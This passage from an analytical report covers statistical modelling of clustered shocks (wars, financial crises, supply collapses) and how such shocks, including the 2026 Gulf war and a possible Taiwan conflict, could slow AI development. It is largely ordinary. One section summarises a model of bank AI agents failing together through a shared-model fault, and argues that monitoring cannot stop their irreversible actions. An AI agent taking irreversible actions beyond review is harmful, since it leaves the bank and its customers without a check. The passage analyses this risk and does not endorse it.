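The standard error of the branching ratio doesn't depend on the number of shocks, because a record with more shocks contains more triggered pairs but also more coincidental ones. Clauset's list of wars covers 181 years. If the effect of a war fades at β = 1 per year, the standard error is 0.10, so we could detect a ratio of 0.2 or more. If β is 0.2, the standard error is 0.24, and we could easily miss a ratio of 0.4.

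Standard errors like these assume that estimates follow a bell curve. In *Bootstrap Inference for Hawkes and General Point Processes*, Cavaliere, Lu and colleagues (2021) point out that estimates from small samples are often very skewed. In their simulations, the usual confidence intervals could contain the true value much less often than they should. They recommend a bootstrap, in which the researcher generates many artificial records from the fitted model, refits the model to each one and uses the spread of the results as the margin of error. This margin is more accurate but may be very wide.

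The search for the best fit can also stop at a peak of the log-likelihood that is not the highest. According to *Multi-kernel property in high-frequency price dynamics under Hawkes model* (2023), the log-likelihood is probably not concave when events are few and triggering is weak, so it may have several peaks. Filimonov and Sornette (2013), in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, found two peaks in data on US stock index futures from March and April 2001, with branching ratios of 0.08 and 1.11. The fit at 1.11 was much worse, but a search that started near it would have ended there. Running the search from many starting points reduces this risk.

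Estimating a branching matrix means fitting more parameters to the same shocks. In *Massively Parallel Exact Inference for Hawkes Processes* (2026), fits to simulated data recovered the matrix with an error below 10% when there were at least 16 events per entry. A matrix for war, financial crisis and supply collapse has nine entries, so it would need 144 shocks. Even that figure is too low, because the simulations used a million events, with at least 4,000 of each kind.

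### Hidden causes that look like triggering

More data would not solve every problem. In a Cox process, the shock rate itself varies at random, and shocks are independent once the rate is known. Frailty models, which medical statisticians use for patients who differ in hidden ways, apply this idea to several kinds of shock or several countries at once:

λ_i(t) = Z(t) h_i(t)

Here h_i(t) is the rate that observable conditions imply for shock i, and Z(t) is a hidden factor that multiplies all the rates. If Z stands for tension between great powers, wars and financial crises both become more common when Z is high, even if neither affects the other. Unlike a common shock, the hidden factor doesn't make them happen at the same moment.

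Even a constant rate can produce this pattern if nobody knows its value. Suppose a forecaster's uncertainty about the rate follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.2 a year. After k shocks in t years, the expected rate is

(1 + k) / (5 + t)

If the first shock comes after one year, the expected rate jumps from 0.17 to 0.33, then falls to 0.18 over five quiet years. A process in which shocks did trigger others according to this formula would produce the same records with exactly the same probabilities. The dates in a single record therefore can't show which explanation is right, however long the record is.

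*Learning with Rare Disasters* (Wachter and Zhu, 2019) uses a similar idea to explain why financial crises have long-lasting effects. Investors in the model don't know the current probability of an economic disaster, so they raise their estimate when one occurs. They can rationally stay pessimistic for years after the true risk has fallen. A war could therefore depress share prices for a long time without making another war more likely. But if frightened investors also stopped lending, their pessimism could trigger a credit crisis.

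Ignoring such variation can raise the estimated branching ratio a lot. *Estimation of the Hawkes Process With Renewal Immigration Using the EM Algorithm* (2014) simulated background events that came in bunches, with a true branching ratio of 0.5. Models that assumed a Poisson background typically gave 0.67 with an exponential kernel and 0.81 with a power law. The power law did worse, probably because its long tail can link events that are far apart in time.

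The best remedy is to measure the suspected cause and include it in the background rate. Data on many countries or companies also help, because a hidden factor should affect them all while contagion should follow trade, loans or borders. Even so, the research on company defaults did not settle how much of the clustering was contagion.

### The dispute over near-critical markets

Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, studied price changes in futures on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, from 1998 to 2011. They fitted a power-law kernel to two months of data at a time and found a branching ratio close to 1 throughout. Taken literally, this means that earlier price changes, rather than news, triggered nearly all later ones.

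Filimonov and Sornette had found lower ratios that rose over the years, using an exponential kernel and windows of 10 to 30 minutes. To explain the difference, Hardiman and colleagues simulated a process with a true ratio of 1 and analysed it with 30-minute windows. The estimates were below 1 and rose over time, much like the earlier results. Short windows miss slow triggering, and as trading became faster, more of the triggering happened within them.

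Filimonov and Sornette replied with their own simulation. Market activity could vary by a factor of two to five from day to day within a two-month period. They therefore generated a Poisson process for each day, with that day's actual average rate and no triggering. When they joined the days together and fitted a Hawkes process, the branching ratio stayed near 1 for most of the 14 years. The rescaled-time test did not reject the fit. After they removed unusually short trading days, the estimate was still above 0.8.

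Each side had shown that the other's method could give the same estimate even when the true branching ratio was very different. *Hawkes processes in finance* (2015) reports that Hardiman and Bouchaud later confirmed a value near 1 without assuming a particular kernel. But their method, described in *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process* (2014), uses the same mean-and-variance formula as the Dutch bankruptcy estimate, so a varying background rate can bias it too. Filimonov, Wheatley and Sornette continued to reject a value near 1 because of such biases. Their objection is convincing, but it doesn't establish their own figure of 0.7 to 0.8, because short windows can miss slow triggering.

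No historical window is well suited to estimating triggering among wars and depressions. Thirty years contain too few major shocks to fit a model, while two centuries include several international orders with different background rates. In one of Filimonov and Sornette's simulations, joining two records whose background rates differed by 40% raised the triggering estimate from 0.5 to 0.9, but those records contained many thousands of events. Among thirty shocks, a 40% difference would be hard to notice and would usually distort the estimate much less. A fivefold difference between a peaceful era and a violent one could still distort it seriously.

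A single long peace can also distort a power-law estimate. Filimonov and Sornette took simulated records with a ratio of 0.7 and stretched 1% of the gaps to twice the length of the longest gap. The power-law estimate rose to 0.98, while the exponential estimate hardly changed. Clauset's list has 94 gaps, one of which lasts 18 years, when the longest would normally be about nine. Anyone who fits a power law to these wars should check how much the result changes without that gap.

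### Missing shocks and double counting

Records also leave out small events, which usually makes triggering look weaker. Sornette and Werner (2005), in *Apparent Clustering and Apparent Background Earthquakes Biased by Undetected Seismicity*, considered small earthquakes that instruments miss but can trigger larger ones. A large earthquake with an unrecorded trigger looks like a background event. In their example, 55% of recorded earthquakes appear to be aftershocks when the true share is 75%.

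A list of wars or crises may omit small events that trigger others, such as a border clash or the failure of a small lender. As a simpler case, suppose the true branching ratio is 0.5 and a list misses half of all shocks at random. The long-run variance-to-mean ratio falls from 4 to 2.5, and the formula for a Hawkes process then gives a branching ratio of 0.37. Gaps in the record can instead raise the estimate if they become rarer over time. A list that misses half of the shocks in the nineteenth century and none in the twentieth contains an artificial rise in the background rate, which a model may wrongly attribute to triggering.

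Recording one shock as several events makes triggering appear where there was none. Suppose 20 independent financial crises happen in a century, and a researcher records ten of them as a banking crisis followed a few months later by a currency crisis. The list now has 30 entries, of which ten closely follow another, so the branching ratio appears to be about 0.33. Nowotny's model, which builds one depression out of several disasters, has a high ratio partly for this reason. Before looking at the dates, researchers should choose a rule for when two events count as one, and then check whether a different rule changes the estimate.

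Imprecise dates cause a similar problem. Filimonov and Sornette simulated independent events at a rate of seven a second, bundled them into one-second packages and treated the times as accurate to a millisecond. The estimated branching ratio was 0.86, although the true value was zero. A list that dates every war to 1 January of its first year would create false bursts in the same way. Spreading the dates randomly over the year avoids these bursts but also hides any triggering within the year. Another option is to fit the model to yearly counts, but the exact likelihood is then difficult to compute, as *Estimating the Hawkes process from a discretely observed sample path* (2024) explains.

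### The technology outages of November 2026

A recent series of outages shows how several of these problems can arise together. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes seven failures in seven days. Microsoft's email and workplace tools went down on 11 November. On 13 November, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide halt to departures in 25 years. United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase had problems on 16 November, followed by Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) on 17 November.

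A Hawkes process fitted to these dates would probably indicate strong triggering, although the US government said there was "zero" indication of a link and the companies said they had no evidence of one. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer. JPMorgan blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update.

There was a partial shared cause, however. AI had helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by websites around the world, and an alert in October led organizations to patch their systems urgently. The director of national intelligence said this patching had caused the NSA's outage, though the agency described the work as scheduled routine maintenance. The defect in Microsoft's fix predates the alert, so the alert can't have caused it. A frailty model, in which hurried patching raises the rate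 of outages everywhere for a few months, would fit the NSA case better than a model in which Apple's outage triggers Marriott's.

Chance may explain much of the rest. If outages of this size happen independently and average two a week, the probability that at least one week in a year has seven or more is about 21%. If they average one a week, it is 0.4%. The conclusion therefore depends on how many comparable outages happen in an ordinary week. These are hard to count because many attract little attention. After airports had shut down across the country, journalists were probably more likely to report a hotel chain's login problem. In that case, the earlier outage made later ones more likely to be recorded without making them more likely to happen.

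### Pooling and priors

The most direct way to get more data is to pool countries, adding up their log-likelihoods and estimating one branching ratio for all of them. With Nowotny's decay rate of 0.368 per year and weak triggering, the formula above gives a standard error of 0.23 for one country over a century and 0.05 for 20 countries. The standard error for 20 countries is too low, because the countries' histories are not independent. Each country also needs its own background rate, for the same reason that sectors did in the Dutch bankruptcy data.

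Prior estimates from related fields can make results more stable when there are only a few relevant cases. Suppose a forecaster expects a war to directly trigger 0.3 financial crises on average, and gives this estimate as much weight as evidence from ten wars. If a review of eight comparable wars finds that they triggered four crises, the updated estimate is (3 + 4) / (10 + 8), or 0.39, compared with 0.5 from the eight wars alone. The weight should be small if the prior comes from a very different process. A prior based on daily stock market data, for example, should count for much less than ten wars.

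### Converting expert answers into branching ratios

Forecasters can also ask experts for conditional probabilities. Few people have an opinion about a branching ratio, but an economist can answer "Given a war, how likely is a financial crisis within two years?" For comparison, the forecaster also needs the chance of a crisis over two years without a war.

Let p be the chance with a war, p_0 the chance without one and h the number of years. If G is the average number of crises that a war triggers directly, the number it triggers within h years has a Poisson distribution with mean G × F(h), where F(h) is the share of the kernel's area that falls within h years. A period without any crisis requires both that no crisis would have happened anyway and that the war triggers none:

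1 − p = (1 − p_0) e^(−G F(h))

Solving for G gives

G = ln[(1 − p_0) / (1 − p)] / F(h)

For an exponential kernel, F(h) = 1 − e^(−βh). Suppose an expert puts the chance of a crisis within two years at 8% without a war and 30% with one. With β = 1 per year, F(2) is 0.86 and G is 0.27/0.86, or 0.32. The table shows how much G depends on the expert's estimate given a war and on how fast the effect fades, with p_0 fixed at 8%.

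| Chance of a crisis within two years of a war | Branching ratio if the effect halves in 8 months (β = 1) | Branching ratio if the effect halves in 3.5 years (β = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| 30% | 0.32 | 0.83 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 1.85 |

Asking the expert a second question, about a longer period, helps to choose between the columns. If the expert says 30% for two years, the faster decay implies about 41% for five years and the slower decay about 52%. An answer near 41% would support the smaller ratio.

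The question can inflate the result because an expert who thinks about everything that might follow a war will include indirect routes, such as a supply collapse that then causes a crisis. In the earlier example with three kinds of shock, a war has a 35% chance of leading to at least one crisis by any route. The formula would convert this to a ratio of 0.43, while the direct ratio in the matrix is 0.30. To avoid counting the indirect routes twice, a forecaster can adjust the whole matrix until simulations reproduce the experts' answers.

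The expert may also treat the war as a sign that the world is dangerous. Asking about a war that starts by accident tomorrow removes most of that effect. A planner who wants to know how much a bank rescue would help needs the answer about the accidental war. The original question is better for forecasting after a real war has begun, because that war is also evidence about hidden causes.

Experts will disagree, and even answers between 20% and 50% mean ratios from 0.16 to 0.71 under the faster decay. Running the forecast at several ratios in this range is better than using only the average ratio. In a model with one kind of shock, the background rate μ should change with the ratio n so that μ/(1 − n) still matches the historical average rate. If that average is 0.2 shocks a year, the background rate is 0.16 at a ratio of 0.2 and 0.06 at a ratio of 0.7. The historical average is also uncertain,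 and more so if shocks trigger one another. With 30 shocks on record, its standard error is about 18% under a Poisson process but 37% at a branching ratio of 0.5, so the forecaster should also try a wider range of average rates at the higher ratios.

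## How shocks reach AI development, and how AI affects shocks

An expert who estimates the chance of a financial crisis after a war has to think through a chain of smaller steps, such as tankers stopping, fuel prices rising, central banks raising interest rates and a borrower failing to refinance a loan. Each entry in a branching matrix combines many such chains into one number. The war between Iran, Israel and the United States, which began in early 2026 and was still going on in December, tested several of these chains at once. It disrupted oil, gas and shipping and cut off almost a third of the world's helium, but by early December neither a financial crisis nor a slowdown in AI spending had followed.

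### Chips and their inputs

AI depends most heavily on TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips for Nvidia, AMD and others. It produces more than 90% of the world's advanced chips, mostly in Taiwan (Kumar, 2026, *Why chips have become the world's most contested resource*). AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which comes almost entirely from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC makes a component of this memory, so a stoppage in Taiwan would delay memory production too. The concentration will last for years, as TSMC plans 13 more advanced plants in Taiwan and only five or six abroad, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese account of the company's October earnings call.

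The war disrupted the supply of helium to these plants but did not damage them. Chipmakers use helium to draw heat away during manufacturing, and it has no affordable substitute. Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) puts Qatar's share of world supply at about 30%, nearly all of which became unavailable when the Strait of Hormuz closed. Taiwan was vulnerable because it bought nearly 88% of its imported rare gases, the group that includes helium, from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*, 2026).

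Other governments then made the shortage worse. Russia restricted helium exports in April to protect its domestic supply, according to St. John (2026) in *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*. China temporarily banned helium exports on 10 July. In *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears*, Hsiao (2026) interpreted the ban as a sign that Beijing expected the trouble in the Middle East to last. This is probably the war's clearest example of triggering, in which one supply loss led to others within about four months.

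Even so, chip production continued. In April, TSMC said that it had safety stocks of helium and suppliers in several regions, and expected no near-term effect on its operations (*Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). By July, the United States had become the leading source of helium for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*, 2026). The American chipmaker Polar Semiconductor said that one of its three suppliers had restricted deliveries, but in November a chemist who follows the shortage told Marketplace that she had not heard of any plant shutting down.

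Chipmakers have a reason to reassure investors, so their sales are better evidence than their statements. In April TSMC expected its 2026 revenue to grow by more than 30% in dollar terms. By October it expected 44% (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026). TSMC had also warned that more expensive gases and chemicals might reduce its profits, but its gross margin was 66.4% in the third quarter, compared with 66.2% in the first.

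With their new supply routes, Asian chipmakers depend more on American helium, and the US government finished selling its federal helium reserve in 2024. An accident at a large American helium plant would now hurt them more than it would have before the war. A Hawkes process with fixed kernels cannot represent this kind of change, in which one shock alters the effect of a later one.

### Energy and shipping

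In May, the World Bank's *Strait of Hormuz disruption sends oil prices surging* called the disruption the largest oil market shock in history. But by mid-June, oil cost only 30% more than before the war. In *Global Economy Endures War Shock*, Georgieva (2026), the head of the International Monetary Fund, attributed this partly to China's use of its oil reserves and to higher production outside the Gulf. She also welcomed a newly announced ceasefire.

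The calm did not last. In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards vowed that not a "single drop" of oil or gas would pass through the strait (Al-Monitor, *Oil tops $90 as Iran warns Hormuz 'will not be safe'*, 2026). On 9 September, Brent crude, the international benchmark, briefly rose above $100 a barrel for the first time since 24 July (Munroe and Mukherjee, *Brent crude rises above $100 a barrel as Middle East conflict intensifies*, 2026).

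Gulf oil exports recovered much more than one would expect from prices. According to the Associated Press' *Oil is still flowing from the Mideast* (2026), crude exports had almost fully recovered by October, then fell to about 80% of their pre-war level in November as Iranian attacks increased. About a third of the oil now leaves by pipeline. The rest goes through the Strait of Hormuz under American protection, on tankers that sail at night with their location systems off and transfer their cargo to other ships in the Gulf of Oman. Analysts consider these arrangements too expensive to sustain, and 26 seafarers have died since the war began. Five tankers struck mines on 30 November and 1 December, but Brent was only $96.30 on 2 December, according to Ship & Bunker's *Oil Gains As Iran Sabre-Rattling Intensifies But Hormuz Flows Remain Intact* (2026), partly because traders expected an oil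 surplus in 2027.

Energy shocks reach AI development mainly through electricity. Epoch AI pointed out that American data centres had some protection because the country produces more gas than it uses. Taiwan, however, imports nearly all its gas and can store less than two weeks' supply. In mid-April TSMC said that the Taiwanese government had secured enough liquefied gas to last through at least May. That covered only about six weeks, but Taiwan could keep buying from other exporters at a higher price. A Chinese blockade would stop those imports, and power cuts could follow within weeks.

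The usual kernel also fits these months poorly. The danger to shipping rose again in July, September and late November, but under that kernel the extra risk from a war starts to fade on the day it breaks out, so it would have fallen steadily since the spring. A more realistic kernel would keep the added rate high until the fighting stops and only then let it decay.

### Finance

Shocks reach AI development more slowly through finance. Higher oil prices raise inflation, central banks respond by raising interest rates, and data centres then cost more to finance. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, described the war as a protracted supply shock that had contributed to higher interest rates. Government bond yields had reached their highest levels in nearly two decades in several advanced economies.

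By October, some of this pressure had reached AI companies' suppliers. Asian chip shares fell sharply as investors worried about US inflation, further rate rises and whether AI companies could pay for their investments, according to the Korean news report *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* (박, 2026). This was about seven months after the war began, but the war was not the only cause. Investors also doubted that AI would earn enough and had heard calls to slow its development.

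AI companies are more exposed to interest rates than they were a few years ago because they now borrow far more. The Bank of England estimates that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is over twice as much as the year before and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The Bank puts these companies' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments, such as leases and guarantees, at more than $4 trillion.

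A company that has borrowed to build a data centre must make its payments even if the chips arrive late. If it defaults, its lenders lose money, and so may the cloud company that guaranteed the lease. Some suppliers also invest in their customers, so a customer's failure can cost them both sales and their investment. The Bank of England concluded that this financing makes stress in one area increasingly likely to spread to others.

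In a branching matrix, that warning applies mainly to the entry for financial crises triggered by supply collapses. This entry was 0.15 crises per collapse in the invented matrix used earlier. Doubling it to 0.30 would raise the average total number of financial crises that follow a war from 0.61 to 0.80, even if the war's direct effect on finance stayed the same.

None of this had produced a crisis by early December. Nasdaq companies lost more than $4 trillion in market value in one week of November, but prices partly recovered. The Bank of England found that some hedge funds had amplified market moves by reducing their borrowing, but that effects on other markets were limited and the UK financial system had been resilient. The global economy was also still holding up, as Georgieva had said it was in June.

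AI spending did not slow either. TSMC raised its planned investment for 2026 from $52–56 billion in April to $60–64 billion by October. It said demand still exceeded supply, even after it had checked its customers' finances and access to power, and that it expected supply to be tighter in 2027.

The AI boom helped the economy cope with the 2026 war. Georgieva and the Bank of England both credit AI investment with supporting growth. A shock that directly hit chip production or AI funding would remove this support. A war that stopped the boom would therefore probably do more economic damage than the 2026 war did.

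### What one war can show

One war without a financial crisis is weak evidence about how many crises wars trigger. If the effect of a war fades at β = 1 per year, only 53% of the crises it triggers directly would arrive in the first nine months. The chance of seeing none in that time is 85% if wars directly trigger 0.3 crises on average, and 59% if they trigger 1.0. A forecaster who started from 0.3 and gave that estimate the weight of ten wars would now lower it to 3/10.53, or 0.285.

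Supply collapses are harder to count. The war triggered one almost immediately if the loss of Qatari helium counts, but none if a collapse has to slow AI development. With a prior of 0.6 collapses per war and the same weight as before, the updated estimate would be 0.66 under the broad rule and 0.57 under the strict one, so the choice of rule affects the estimate more than the evidence does. The forecaster also has to treat the ceasefire and the renewed fighting consistently, as one war or as two.

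The case is more informative about mechanisms. It shows that chipmakers could survive the loss of 30% of the world's helium for at least nine months, that exporters could keep most of the Gulf's oil moving despite attacks on shipping, and that governments responded to a shortage by restricting exports. Each finding narrows the range of plausible effects of the next Gulf disruption, but none gives a probability for wars in general. The same shock would also have different effects now, because some of the oil reserves that cushioned it are gone.

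### A war over Taiwan

The Middle East war removed inputs that chipmakers could buy elsewhere, but a war over Taiwan would cut off the supply of chips themselves. In 2022 Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimated the cost of a blockade, and in 2023 the Institute for Economics and Peace, a think tank, did the same. Bloomberg Economics modelled both a blockade and a war in 2024. Avril Haines, then US director of national intelligence, gave the Senate an estimate for TSMC alone in 2023.

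| Source | Scenario | What the estimate measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haines | TSMC stops production | Yearly loss to the world economy for the first several years | $600 billion to over $1 trillion |
| Rhodium Group | Blockade | Economic activity at risk, before sanctions or a military response | Well over $2 trillion |
| Institute for Economics and Peace | Blockade | Fall in world output in the first year | 2.8%, or $2.7 trillion |
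| Bloomberg Economics | Blockade | Fall in world output in the first year | 5% |
| Bloomberg Economics | War involving the United States | Fall in world output in the first year | About 10%, or $10 trillion |

Much of the spread comes from what the estimates cover. Haines's figure concerns chips, while Bloomberg's war scenario also includes lost trade with China, sanctions and falling financial markets. Rhodium counted activity at risk, some of which companies might save by finding other suppliers. Bloomberg's figure for a blockade is almost twice that of the Institute for Economics and Peace, so assumptions about trade, finance and substitution matter even when two scenarios have the same name. All five estimates predate most of the current AI boom, and none measures the delay to AI development.

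Recovery time depends on what happens to the plants. After a short blockade that left them intact, TSMC might resume production within months. But Kumar describes American contingency plans to evacuate TSMC's engineers and a proposal in a US Army journal to bomb the plants to keep them out of Chinese hands. ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, can reportedly disable those machines remotely. So even if China captured the plants, it might not be able to use them.

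Replacing the plants would take at least three years and $350 billion, according to a 2021 study by the Boston Consulting Group and the US Semiconductor Industry Association. TSMC's current projects suggest that timeline is optimistic for a wartime effort. It had finished building its second Arizona plant by April 2026 but doesn't plan volume production there until the third quarter of 2027. Other companies would also need ASML's machines and experienced engineers, and equipment was already scarce in 2026.

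Existing data centres outside the region would keep running, so AI development would slow rather than stop. Suppose the stock of AI chips would normally double every year, and a war cuts deliveries to a tenth of the planned number. AI companies would have 1.1 times their original stock after one year instead of twice as much, and 1.7 times after three years instead of eight times. They would normally have reached 1.7 times after about nine months, so the war would have set their hardware back by more than two years. Stockpiles would not help for long. TSMC held 80 days of inventory at the end of March, but much of a chipmaker's inventory is unfinished wafers inside its plants.

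The effects would also come in a different order than in 2026. Share prices would fall on the first day, before any data centre ran short of chips, and lenders might stop funding new data centres within weeks. Since a full blockade would almost certainly cause both disruptions, a common-shock model suits this case better than a Hawkes process that uses an average number of crises per war.

### How AI could raise or lower the shock rate

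AI progress could also change how often shocks happen. A government that expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage from AI has a reason to act first. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states would threaten to sabotage one another's most dangerous AI projects, initially with cyberattacks and, as a last resort, with strikes on data centres. They expected this threat to keep the peace by deterring attempts to dominate. If deterrence failed, the attacks themselves would be shocks that slow AI development.

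Cyberattacks may also become more common. The Bank of England warned that more capable AI agents and open-weight models, which anyone can download, have made cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability. It was also concerned that financial companies increasingly rely on the same technologies and providers.

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) modelled many companies whose AI agents take actions, such as making trades, and run on the same underlying model. A fault in the shared model is a common jump that harms all the agents at once, while contagion from one agent to another follows a Hawkes process.

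The common jump limits how much protection comes from having many separate banks. Suppose 100 banks each have a 2% chance per year of a serious agent failure. If the failures are independent, the chance of 20 or more in the same year is less than one in a trillion. If half of each bank's risk comes from a fault in a model they all share, the chance is about 1%, and adding more banks doesn't reduce it. Cutting the links between agents would stop failures from spreading between them but would not remove the shared fault. A shared model also attracts attackers, because they can use one weakness against every bank.

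Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring agents cannot lower the risk of an irreversible disaster, and that only preventive measures can, such as relying less on a single AI model. This follows from their assumption that reviewers can't intercept the irreversible action, which is reasonable for a leaked password but less so for a large payment, since a bank can hold the payment for an hour while someone checks it. Their numbers are illustrative, so their model shows how agents could fail together but not how often they will.

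AI could lower the shock rate too. It might find software flaws before attackers do, warn governments of a shortage early enough to build up stocks, or help negotiators verify an agreement. Defensive work can also cause disruptions at first, as the hurried patching behind one of the November outages showed. Faster repair would not make shocks less frequent, but fewer of them would overlap if, for example, AI helped engineers restore a damaged power grid in one month instead of six.

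AI could raise or lower the overall rate of shocks, and its effect may change during the takeoff. Attackers need only one working exploit, while defenders have to update thousands of systems, so the rate could rise first and fall later.

### A background rate that moves with AI capability

A simple way to include these effects is to let the background rate depend on how far the takeoff has progressed:

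μ(t) = μ_0 e^(γ a(t))

Here a(t) measures AI capability, from 0 at the start of the takeoff to 1 at the end, and μ_0 is the background rate at the start. AI progress makes background shocks more common if γ is positive and less common if γ is negative. With γ = ln 2 (about 0.69), the background rate doubles over the takeoff.

Suppose capability rises steadily over ten years, the starting rate is 0.1 a year, and no shock triggers another.

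| Background rate by the end of the takeoff | Expected shocks | Chance of none | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 1.44 | 24% | 18% |
| Stays the same | 1.00 | 37% | 8% |
| Halves | 0.72 | 49% | 4% |

A forecaster who thinks AI is equally likely to double or halve the rate of shocks gets a 36% chance of no shocks in ten years, almost the same as with a constant rate. But uncertainty about AI's effect acts as another hidden common cause, because a doubled rate would apply to all ten years. This raises the chance of three or more shocks from 8% to 11%.

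The model becomes more complicated once shocks also slow AI. Let v(a) be the speed of AI progress at capability a. The expected number of background shocks over the whole takeoff is then

∫ μ(a) / v(a) da from a = 0 to a = 1

Slower progress means more time at each level of capability, and so more exposure to the risks at that level. In the doubling example, suppose a war halts progress for two years when a is 0.5. The background rate is then 0.14 a year, so the halt adds 0.28 expected shocks and raises the total from 1.44 to 1.73. But if we count only the first ten years, the total falls from 1.44 to 1.35, because AI has not yet reached the most dangerous levels. A forecast therefore has to specify whether it covers a fixed decade or the whole takeoff.

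With this feedback, clusters are no longer independent, because a war that delays AI also changes the rate of later background shocks. The formulas based on 1 − n therefore no longer hold. Thinning still works if the simulation tracks capability as well as past shocks. When γ is positive, the rate can rise between shocks, so the ceiling in the first step must be at least the highest rate that AI progress could produce before the next check.

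Forecasters can't estimate γ from history, since nearly all recorded wars and crises happened before AI could have influenced them. Data from the takeoff would also be hard to interpret, because forecasters could mistake a background rate that rises with AI for shocks triggering one another. They will have to choose γ by judgement and should try both positive and negative values. They may also need to let the branching matrix change with AI capability, because AI companies' growing debts could raise the number of crises that each supply collapse triggers even if γ were zero.

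## Disruption risk over a ten-year takeoff

If shocks that could slow AI occur independently at a long-run average of one every five years, a ten-year takeoff has a 14% chance of having none. If each shock directly triggers an average of 0.5 more, with the same long-run rate, that chance rises to 37%, but the chance of six or more shocks also rises, from 1.7% to 9.4%. These rates and branching ratios are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for the shocks that matter to AI.

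### Two models with the same average

The independent model is a Poisson process with a rate of 0.2 shocks a year. The clustered model is a Hawkes process with a branching ratio of 0.5, a background rate of 0.1 shocks a year, and no earlier shocks still triggering new ones when the decade begins. For now, we also assume a short memory, meaning that shocks trigger others soon enough that nearly every cluster that begins in the decade also ends in it.

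The number of clusters in the decade then has a Poisson distribution with mean θ = μT = 0.1 × 10 = 1, and the size of each cluster follows the Borel distribution. Finner, Kern and Scheer (2014), in *On some compound distributions with Borel summands*, describe the same arrangement in insurance, where a random number of initial claims each lead to further claims. The total number of shocks follows the generalised Poisson distribution:

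P(N = k) = θ (θ + nk)^(k−1) e^(−θ − nk) / k!

Consul and Jain introduced this distribution in 1973, according to *On the Generalized Poisson Distribution* (2006). Its mean here is 2, as in the independent model, but its variance is 8 instead of 2.

The case of two shocks shows where the formula comes from. The decade could contain one cluster (37%) of two shocks (18%), which has a 6.8% chance. Or it could contain two clusters (18%) of one shock each (0.61 × 0.61), which also has a 6.8% chance. The total is 13.5%, which matches the formula with k = 2.

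| Shocks in ten years | Independent | Clustered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5% | 36.8% |
| 1 | 27.1% | 22.3% |
| 2 | 27.1% | 13.5% |
| 3 | 18.0% | 8.6% |
| 4 | 9.0% | 5.6% |
| 5 | 3.6% | 3.8% |
| 6 or more | 1.7% | 9.4% |

Clustering makes intermediate numbers of shocks less likely and very low or very high numbers more likely. Whether it makes a "bad decade" more likely depends on how many shocks count as bad. The chance of three or more shocks is 32% if they are independent and 27% if they cluster, but the chance of four or more is higher with clustering, at 19% compared with 14%. The chance of ten or more is about 1 in 20,000 in the independent model and 2.8% in the clustered one.

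The next table varies the branching ratio and adjusts the background rate to keep the long-run rate at 0.2 a year.

| Branching ratio | Background rate | None | 1 or 2 | 3 to 5 | 6 or more | 10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.20 | 14% | 54% | 31% | 1.7% | 0.005% |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 20% | 48% | 27% | 4.5% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 37% | 36% | 18% | 9.4% | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 67% | 17% | 7% | 8.7% | 5.2% |

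At a ratio of 0.8, a new cluster begins only once every 25 years, so two decades out of three have no shocks, and six or more shocks are slightly less likely than at 0.5. But ten or more are almost twice as likely as at 0.5.

A forecaster who considers ratios of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 equally plausible should average their results, which gives a 41% chance of no shock and a 7.5% chance of six or more. Nowotny's ratio of 0.55 falls close to the third row, but it describes disasters within depressions rather than separate shocks.

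### Which rate to hold fixed

In these tables, more triggering means fewer background shocks, because the total stays the same. If we instead hold the background rate at 0.1 a year, triggering can only add shocks.

| Branching ratio | Expected shocks | None | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.00 | 37% | 0.06% |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 37% | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 37% | 9.4% |
| 0.8 | 5.00 | 37% | 22% |

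Adding triggering to independent shocks doesn't change the chance that no shock occurs, because nothing can be triggered until a first shock happens. Two forecasters who agree on a branching ratio of 0.5 could therefore disagree about whether triggering makes an undisturbed takeoff more likely, if one compares the model with independent shocks at 0.2 a year and the other with independent shocks at 0.1 a year.

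The right comparison depends on how the rate was estimated. A historian who counts 30 wars, crises and supply collapses in 150 years gets a rate of 0.2 per year that already includes triggered shocks, so the long-run rate should stay fixed. An analyst who adds up the odds of each way a new crisis could start, without considering what each would set off, has estimated a background rate, so triggered shocks add to the total.

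The two are easy to confuse. If the historian's 0.2 is mistakenly used as the background rate, with a branching ratio of 0.5, the model gives an expected four shocks in the decade instead of the two implied by the record. The chance of six or more rises to 25%.

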